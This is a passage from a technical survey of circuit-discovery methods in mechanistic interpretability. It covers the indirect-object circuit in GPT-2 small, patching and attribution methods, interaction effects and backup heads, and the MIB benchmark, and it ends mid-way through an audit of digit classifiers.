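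| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are disabled |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over corrupted prompts from the same template. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

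A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two redundant routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them scores perfectly. A complete circuit should also behave like the model after damage. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K some set of heads in the circuit. Then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. There are too many sets to try them all. The score was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that built up K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. The model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

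The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove so that removing the head as well would clearly change the result. Every head passed, though some barely did. With most of the name-moving heads removed, also removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original 3.56.

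Faithfulness turned out to be a weak test. A naive circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Yet it was much less complete than the full circuit on the random and whole-class tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that Wang and colleagues compared two averages, so a circuit can look accurate even if its logit difference is too high on some sentences and too low on others.

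The circuit also leaves the MLP layers intact. Disabling every MLP layer after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task without them. The circuit describes how information about the names moves between positions, but explains little of what the MLPs do with it.

Some of the best evidence for the account comes from testing one of its predictions. If the model finds "John" by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

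The mechanism also appears in a larger model, GPT-2 medium. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same types of head there. The model also uses many of them for a different task, naming the colour of one object in a list of coloured objects. Of the most important heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, partly because its inhibition heads sent a noisy signal. Adjusting four heads to act more as they do in the IOI task raised accuracy to 93.7%. If the IOI circuit were only a list of heads chosen to fit one set of sentences, it would be unlikely to help this much with another task.

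### Scoring the connections automatically

Tracing the IOI circuit took a lot of human judgement. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the complete network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the value on one incoming connection with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

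GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC decides whether to keep each connection once, in a fixed order. When either of two connections would be enough for the answer, removing the first has no effect, so ACDC discards it and keeps the second. The resulting circuit can be faithful and still contain only half of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts. On two tiny networks with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

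Testing tens of thousands of connections separately is slow even in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that gives gradients in training. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope of the final score with respect to the receiver's input:

estimated effect = (sender's source value − sender's base value) · slope at the receiver

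This method treats the network as linear near the base run. In the two-layer example, the first layer's output rises from 2 to 4 and the slope of the square at 3 is 6, so the estimate for that connection is 12, while the true effect is 16. The error can be much larger where a function is flat near the base value, because the slope there is close to zero, and so is the estimate, even when the true effect is large.

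A version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several inputs between the base and the source. In the example, as the input goes from 1 to 2, the stream goes from 3 to 6 and the average slope is 9. This gives an estimate of 18, which is closer but too high because the method moves every path at once and includes some of their interaction. *EAP-GP* describes related problems with gradients in real models and proposes a different route between the inputs that avoids the flat regions.

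EAP-IG was the strongest basic method on the MIB benchmark, but its scores can be unstable. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed the scores on ten resampled datasets and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's connections on the IOI task switched between helping and hurting the answer. They also replaced the usual greedy selection of connections with an exact optimiser, which found circuits with much higher total scores but only slightly better faithfulness. The scores therefore seem to be a larger problem than the selection method.

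All these methods score single connections, and many paths can share a connection. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the values along one complete path from the input to the output, and it recovered the known circuit on the IOI task. The method isolates the path properly, but the number of candidate paths grows so quickly that no search can cover them all in a large model.

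### Testing a whole hypothesis

Wang and colleagues used path patching to test one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to test a claim about any number of paths. The researcher lists the paths that should matter and gives all the others a different input. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change.

They applied this to induction in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The usual account has three parts. A previous-token head supplies the key of the induction head, and both the query and the value come straight from the token at their own position. The researchers measured how much of the induction heads' behaviour this account explained:

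share explained = 1 − (average change in loss when the supposedly unimportant paths get another input) / (average change when every path through the induction heads does)

The standard account explained only 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding paths through the first layer's heads at the same positions raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the heads also copied words that were likely to recur whatever came before them, and including the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

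*Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, goes further by testing claims about what each component computes. The researcher states which features of the input each component's value depends on. They then replace that value with one from a random input that shares those features, and do the same for everything the component reads. If the hypothesis is correct, the replacements should leave the model's performance intact, whereas a swap in causal abstraction should change the output as the algorithm predicts.

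One hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the first "John". To test it, a scrub would replace the heads' outputs with those from sentences that have different names in the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues made a swap like this, the logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 2.45. The hypothesis accounts for about 69% of the original logit difference, and the rest depends on the name itself. A full scrub would make replacements throughout the circuit at the same time, so that normal values elsewhere couldn't mask a mistake in one part of the hypothesis.

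Causal scrubbing takes more computation because its extra detail requires several inputs per trial. Path patching needs only two, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe it as a special case of causal scrubbing that doesn't specify what the components compute. They also warn that a hypothesis can pass their test and still be incomplete. For example, if several components determine the answer by majority vote, any set containing a majority explains the output perfectly, even if it leaves out other components that vote.

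### Path methods in 2025 and 2026

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the IOI study is still the standard example of tracing a circuit by hand. A 2026 study re-measured the circuit's backup heads, whose effects depend on the state of other heads. *APP* (2025) describes path patching as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, but says it takes a lot of compute and proposes pruning the candidates before patching.

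Researchers now also use it outside language. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. The study reports confidence intervals for eleven path effects, which few earlier circuit studies did. But it measures how much the receiver's output changes, and a large change may not alter the model's classification. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), researchers ablated single connections in small transformers, then checked each circuit by adding and removing connections. The check led them to drop one connection and add another, so the single ablations were a good but imperfect guide.

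For large models, the best-known approach is the attribution graph, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 and applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers that breaks their computation into features, which are directions that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. They then freeze the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values for one prompt. This makes each feature's direct effect on a later feature's input linear, so the contributions from different features add up. The graph shows the strongest connections.

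One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions are important because the graph describes the substitute model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly. Each graph also covers a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit is meant to hold for a family of sentences.

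Freezing attention also hides the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with frozen attention could show "Mary" reaching the output, but not why the model attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

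## Interactions and backup heads: the indirect-object circuit measured again

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they disabled all three name movers at once and GPT-2 small still gave the right answer. Most researchers now patch heads one at a time and rank them by their effects, which makes it easy to miss a backup. In 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the indirect-object task again to work out what such a ranking measures. They patched each of the model's 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 clean prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that had three unrelated names.

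### The interaction effect from four runs

Noising a component M gives its NIE, and denoising gives its PIE. Between them, the two measurements take four runs: clean, noised, denoised and corrupted. The interaction effect, INT, is the gap between the two:

INT = NIE − PIE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

So NIE = PIE + INT, an algebraic identity that holds for any network. PIE is what M contributes when the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt, and INT is how much that contribution changes when the rest processes the clean prompt instead.

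*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network that makes a good test case. Its input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0.

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A's clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A's corrupted value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
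| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denoising A changes the output from 0 to 1, so PIE is 1. Noising A leaves the output at 1 because B is still 1, so NIE is 0 and INT is −1. The values for B are the same. If the output were 1 only when both copies were 1, INT would be +1.

In a transformer, INT can take any value because every component has a bypass. The residual stream carries earlier information around an attention head, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs to the same stream. Later layers usually respond nonlinearly to the sum, so the effect of changing one term depends on the others.

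### How the choice of prompts changes the ranking

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of INT:

|INT| ≤ (change in M's output) × (change in the bypass) × (largest curvature of the later layers)

Both changes result from switching prompts. The curvature measures how far the later layers are from responding linearly.

The two-layer network from the previous section shows why all three matter. When its input went from 1 to 2, the first layer's output went from 2 to 4, the bypass went from 1 to 2, and the second layer squared their sum. The four runs give squares of 9, 25, 16 and 36, so the first layer has a PIE of 25 − 9 = 16, an NIE of 36 − 16 = 20 and an INT of 20 − 16 = 4. If the input had gone only from 1 to 1.5, the changes in the first layer's output and the bypass would have been half as large, and INT would have been 1. If the second layer had multiplied the sum by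 a constant instead of squaring it, INT would have been zero.

The rankings by NIE and PIE should therefore agree when the prompts are similar. The rank correlation of 0.996 for singular and plural words, mentioned earlier, fits this. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. The correlation fell as low as 0.15 with three new names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for the task of completing a year with a larger number.

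Using similar prompts is not a good solution, however, because it can hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by NIE, although head 5.5 ranks second with three new names. This is presumably because swapping the names does not change the position of the repeated name, and that position is the main information these heads pass on.

### Heads that move up and down the rankings

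The table below gives Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results for eight heads, in units of logit difference. Ranks run from 1, the head that helps the right answer most, to 144, the head that hurts it most.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
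| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 is the clearest case. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than two thirds of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the intact model. Replacing its output in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for nearly all of the loss. Head 9.6 even appears harmful when measured by NIE, although it copies the right name.

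The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also rank lower by NIE (15 to 128) than by PIE (4 to 12).

Ranking by PIE has the opposite problem. It leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads out of the top 26, while ranking by NIE includes all nine. These heads help the name movers attend to the right position. In the corrupted run, that position holds a different name, so attending there can't make the name movers copy "Mary". Almost all of these heads' effect counts as INT because they have an effect only when the right name is there to copy.

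In the published rankings, the top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. Together, the two lists cover 23. The other three, the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2, are near the bottom of both rankings because they push the model towards the wrong name. A researcher could find these three by also checking the bottom of either ranking, but would still need both top-26 lists to find the other 23.

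PIE also varies a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair occurs when other parts of a model compensate for a disabled component. On the indirect-object task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes it to backup heads and negative name movers. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the names and the negative name movers attend more. With the name movers disabled, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it, while the negative name movers attend less to "Mary" and so suppress it less. Both changes raise the logit of "Mary", the correct name. If they slightly overcompensate for the loss of head 9.6, they would explain its negative NIE.

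Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. The study replaced each head's output with its value from another input, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the loss of the head's direct contribution. If the logit falls by less than the head contributed, other components have compensated. To avoid measuring noise, the study used only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers were partly repaired, across model sizes and families. The repair was rarely complete, so noising usually understates a head's contribution without hiding it completely.

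Wang and colleagues had guessed that the backup heads came from dropout. But *The Hydra Effect* found that later attention layers compensated for a disabled one even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. It also found that late MLP layers normally suppress the most likely token. If they suppress it less when it loses support, some of the apparent repair may come from that weaker suppression.

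A component with a backup should have a negative INT, as in the network with two copies of the input. But INT doesn't identify the backup. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether the backup heads stand in for the three name movers by ablating the name movers together and measuring each backup head's NIE again. If a head does stand in for them, its NIE should rise.

Removing the name movers changed the NIE by at most 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that most resemble name movers, so something else must be reducing their effect in the clean run. Head 10.2 had a small INT of −0.07, but its NIE grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 had an INT of almost zero, but its NIE went from −0.36 to 0.24, which means it hurts the answer in the intact model and helps when the name movers are gone.

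MLP layers can back each other up too. When GPT-2 small completes a year with a larger number, ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier researchers described these layers mainly as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, but in a pure chain, ablating both should lower the score by less than the sum.

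### Why ablating 26 heads costs more than ablating 144

Cross-interaction is the amount by which the damage from ablating two components together exceeds the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. It is 0.216 for those two MLP layers and 1 for the two copies of the input. Researchers can also calculate it for groups of components, and the result for the indirect-object circuit is odd.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
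|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This was also true for 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so it doesn't come from a few unusual sentences. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5.

Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit is disabled, because the outside heads then push towards the wrong name. A plausible reason is that they are still processing a prompt in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Without the heads that suppress the repeated name, they may favour the more frequent one. Replacing every head's output with its value from the three-name prompt removes the heads' information about either name, so the model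 should have little preference between the two.

This is a problem for circuit research because the faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, and scores for single heads can't predict the result. By this measure, the circuit falls short of the model by 1.44, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported. Their test used averages over the three-name prompts instead of single prompts and treated token positions differently.

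### The same circuit under other tests

Miller and colleagues had shown in 2024 that such choices strongly affect the score. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by ablating whole heads, and ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and used the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model's did. They find this worrying because, of the versions they tried, this one best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from single prompts rather than averages, and when they ignored token positions.

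The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and on some its score reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

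Even when a model's algorithm is known, different ablation tests can disagree about which connections belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues looked at a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so it counts the connection as part of the circuit, while resample ablation leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, and so excludes the connection. The right circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names.

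### One task, several mechanisms

Averaging over prompts also assumes that the model handles them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. On a scale where 1 would match the full model, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit for the box questions scored 0.60 on those questions and 0.12 on addition.

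They then searched for one circuit on an even mixture of the two tasks. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of the separate circuits. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher could not tell from its faithfulness alone that it combined two mechanisms.

This could also happen by accident within what a researcher regards as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 comparisons across three models, both circuits worked on each other's variant. Only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the indirect-object task, both circuits worked in only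 3 of 21 comparisons.

A one-way failure is weak evidence of a different mechanism, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. The method that scored the connections can also be unstable. The seven cases where neither circuit worked are stronger evidence, and four of them come from the indirect-object task.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for every group. This cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. Within a task, it gave circuits that each explained a different variant in four of the seven clearest cases, compared with two for random grouping. In the other comparisons, it was not consistently better than random grouping, so it is more useful for suggesting a division than for confirming one.

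### Several circuits, equally faithful

Even when there is one task, one mechanism for every prompt and an agreed test, faithfulness may not identify a single circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with the network that has two copies of its input. When B is ablated to zero, A still gives the right answer every time, so a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. A circuit containing only B and a circuit containing both are also perfectly faithful.

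Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, since they are interchangeable and any rule that treats them alike must produce a tie. The paper also cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits, all both faithful and minimal.

Setting A or B to 1 while the input is 0 does decide between them. When A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves only the circuit with both. This is the same swap that gave a PIE of 1, and it is an interchange intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such swaps distinguish explanations better than ablation does. In this example, we knew which swaps to try. In a large network, the redundant routes may operate only on some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which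 swaps will reveal them. High IIA also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique, as the carry digit showed.

The paper recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence, for example by saying that either A or B is sufficient, instead of choosing one. It argues that researchers who believe the network has one true mechanism, and who might object that this gives up too early, also need evidence that rules out the alternatives. This seems right, because a high faithfulness score is not enough to establish that they have found the true mechanism, even if one exists.

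### Using interactions, and what it costs

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against removing INT, even though it distorts the usual ranking, because a ranking by PIE misses the heads that detect the repeated name. They would rather study INT directly, as epidemiologists study interactions between causes. In one study of a stomach infection, for example, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, and a single average would have hidden both effects.

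In GPT-2 small, the sign and size of INT reflect some of the heads' known roles. Name movers have a strongly negative INT, while heads that supply information to them have a positive INT and a PIE near zero. A large INT is also a sign that a head's score depends on the choice of prompts. Someone who has already noised every head needs only one extra patched run per head, plus the corrupted run, to compute INT.

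A single head's INT doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. The S-inhibition heads and the duplicate-token heads depend on each other, so ablating both reduces performance by less than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover together reduces performance by more than the sum, even though duplicate-token heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT. Heimersheim and Nanda's AND and OR gates describe the first pair but not the second, in which the negative name mover does harm only because the S-inhibition head is working.

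Researchers have to ablate heads in combination to find such relationships. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test, but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say an exact search is impossible for current models. They hope that grouping heads with similar interactions will narrow the search, perhaps with AI agents running the experiments. They acknowledge that they could interpret the groups in this circuit only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by ablating them in groups.

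Head 11.2 suggests that the search may be hard to narrow. INT compares a head's effect when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt with its effect when the rest processes the corrupted one. Head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful when only the name movers are disabled, a condition INT doesn't measure. The head's INT of 0.002 would have given a researcher no reason to test it further.

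## Tests with known or shared answers: the MIB benchmark and compiled networks

Most of the studies described so far used their own prompts, ablations and scores, and the indirect-object circuit shows how much those choices matter. This makes it hard to tell from separate papers which method works best. Researchers can compare methods more fairly by running them all on the same tasks with the same score, or by testing them on networks built to have a known mechanism.

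Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a shared test called the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One track is for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find variables. Both use four tasks:

- indirect-object sentences
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
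- ARC, a set of school science questions with four choices, in an easy and a hard version

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It leaves out tasks that a model does badly, since there is little mechanism to find. GPT-2 small, for example, answered only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Every base prompt has fixed source prompts, so nobody can raise a score by choosing easier pairs. The organisers also keep some test prompts private. For the indirect-object task, these contain names and objects absent from the public data.

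### Scoring circuits of every size

The circuit track starts from faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the source prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

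Larger circuits usually score higher on faithfulness, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 when they include less than 20% of the connections and 1 when they include more. CPR is then 0.8 and CMD is 0.2. If the larger circuits instead had a faithfulness of 2, because they left out components that work against the right answer, CPR would double to 1.6 but CMD would worsen to 1.0. Leaving out the negative name movers can therefore improve a circuit's CPR, although a full account of the mechanism should include them.

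The table shows CMD for six methods. It also shows results from a test on a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen. Because they knew which connections were in the circuit, they could measure how often a method scores a connection inside it above one outside it (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Method | CMD, names, GPT-2 small | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
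|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching, source prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (slopes averaged between the two inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

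EAP-IG did best on average across all the models and tasks, on both CPR and CMD. Methods that score whole components did poorly, probably because including one component means including all its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, given that the attribution methods only approximate what it computes. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately and so can miss interactions between them.

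Edge attribution patching with mean ablation has a much worse CMD than EAP-IG on the first three tests, but it was better at picking out the right connections in the network with a known circuit. Its CMD is poor partly because the benchmark ablates with source prompts, which favours methods that do the same. The known-circuit result comes from only one small network, but it gives some reason to doubt that the method with the best CMD has found the most accurate circuit.

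### Finding variables with rotations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

In the variable track, researchers submit a place in the network and a way of dividing its activations into features. The benchmark swaps the chosen features between prompts and measures IIA, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base prompt labels its choices A, B, C and D, and the source prompt labels them Q, R, S and T, with the right answer in second place. Swapping in the source prompt's position should make the model answer "B", while swapping in its letter should make the model answer "R". A method that can't separate the two variables will fail one of these tests.

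Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, which learns a rotation for each variable, with two methods that use ready-made features. One uses the model's neurons, which are single coordinates of the activation vector. The other uses features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that other researchers had trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For both methods, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose the features that gave the highest IIA.

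The table gives the average IIA over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets. The first four columns are for the easy ARC questions.

| Features | Position, Gemma-2 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
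| SAE features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performed best and that SAE features were no better than neurons. DAS's lead is clearest for the position variable and in averages over layers. At the best layer, neurons did slightly better than DAS for the letter variable.

DAS had an advantage over SAEs because it fits its directions to the variable being tested, while the SAEs were trained without reference to the task. Neurons had no such advantage, so the comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs. This track tests only variables that a researcher had already named, so SAEs might still be useful for suggesting variables that nobody had thought of.

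### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited other researchers to beat these results. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and one team submitted two methods for finding variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

The entry with the strongest CPR averaged the scores from three attribution methods with those from a slower method that learns which connections to remove. On the indirect-object task, its CPR was 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. EAP-IG's CMD on this task was already 0.03 and 0.02, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions,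 CPR in Qwen-2.5 rose only from 1.16 to 1.19, and the team did not submit results for the two larger models.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the same change can improve CPR and worsen CMD. They discarded connections whose scores changed sign when they resampled the data. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, this improved CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but made CMD about eleven times worse, from 0.025 to 0.285. They therefore used the filter only in their CPR entry. For CMD, they instead required a minimum share of the connections to have positive scores, and the best share varied between models and tasks.

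In the variable track, Arad and colleagues report significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear maps. But a flexible map also produced the spurious carry on this benchmark's addition task, so a high rank in the track is weak evidence unless the team has tested its map on untrained networks and nonsense targets.

### Compiled networks and missing interactions

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and compare the circuit it finds with the program. Conmy and colleagues did this with ACDC. InterpBench, a collection of networks with known circuits, includes 129 Tracr programs.

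Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect, INT, in all 129. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching the component changed the output.

This follows because Tracr gives each variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. Patching a variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts.

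A program that outputs 1 when a text has more *a*s than *b*s would be an exception. Suppose the clean prompt has three *a*s and two *b*s, and the corrupted prompt has one *a* and four *b*s. Putting the corrupted count of *a*s into the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0, so NIE is 1. Putting the clean count into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, since three is less than four, so PIE is 0 and INT is 1.

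In most of the compiled networks, noising and denoising give the same effects, and no backup heads hide a component's importance. A method that fails on these networks is probably unreliable, but they are an easy test because they lack the interactions that made head 9.9 look unimportant in GPT-2 small. Scores from them are likely to overstate how well a method would do on an ordinary language model, especially a method that tests components one at a time. The result may not apply to the network that Mueller and colleagues trained for their benchmark, since training does not necessarily keep variables as separate as a compiler does.

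### An audit of 50 small image classifiers

Building a network for a task also doesn't guarantee that it uses the intended algorithm. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) audited 50 small networks on a task with three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The network has to determine whether one of the other two digits is large, using the left one if the first digit is small and the right one if the first digit is large.

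In the images used for the initial observations, large digits were always red and small digits always green. Suppose that the first digit is a red 7, the left digit a green 2 and the right digit a red 9. A network selects the 9 and answers "large" whether it uses shape or colour. If someone recolours the 7 green, a network that uses shape still selects the 9, but one that uses colour selects the 2 and answers "small".

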